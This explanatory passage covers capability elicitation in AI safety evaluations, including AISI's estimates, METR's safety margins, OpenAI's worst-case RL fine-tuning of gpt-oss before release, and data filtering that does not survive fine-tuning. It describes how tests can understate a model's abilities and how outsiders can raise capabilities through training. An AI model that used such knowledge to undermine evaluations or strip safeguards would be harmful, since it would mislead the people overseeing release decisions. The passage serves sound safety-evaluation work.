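Safety evaluators need to judge what others could get out of a model after its release, including with methods the evaluators haven't tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A test that uses only a simple prompt could therefore considerably understate a model's abilities. METR (2024), which evaluates AI systems, suggested adding a safety margin for later improvements and made preliminary estimates of its size using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

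A developer can also train the model and see how capable it becomes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before it released its gpt-oss models. They assumed an outsider whose computing budget could exceed a million dollars, and used RL to raise the larger model's performance in two risk areas as far as they could. The trained model remained below OpenAI's o3 overall, which contributed to the decision to release the gpt-oss models.

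A test that uses expensive training is more informative about cheap methods when the training fails. If expensive training can't produce an ability, a few hundred examples probably won't either, unless the expensive method was badly chosen. If the training succeeds, the ability might have been easy to elicit or might have needed most of the budget. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give competing open models the same training, which they acknowledge understates what those models could do.

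Removing knowledge from the pretraining data doesn't reliably keep a model from gaining it in later training. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering worked in open-weight protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Developers' policies can also be vague about how their assessments allow for later training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for explaining this, and recommended that it specify which improvements it had tried and how it had forecast the rest.
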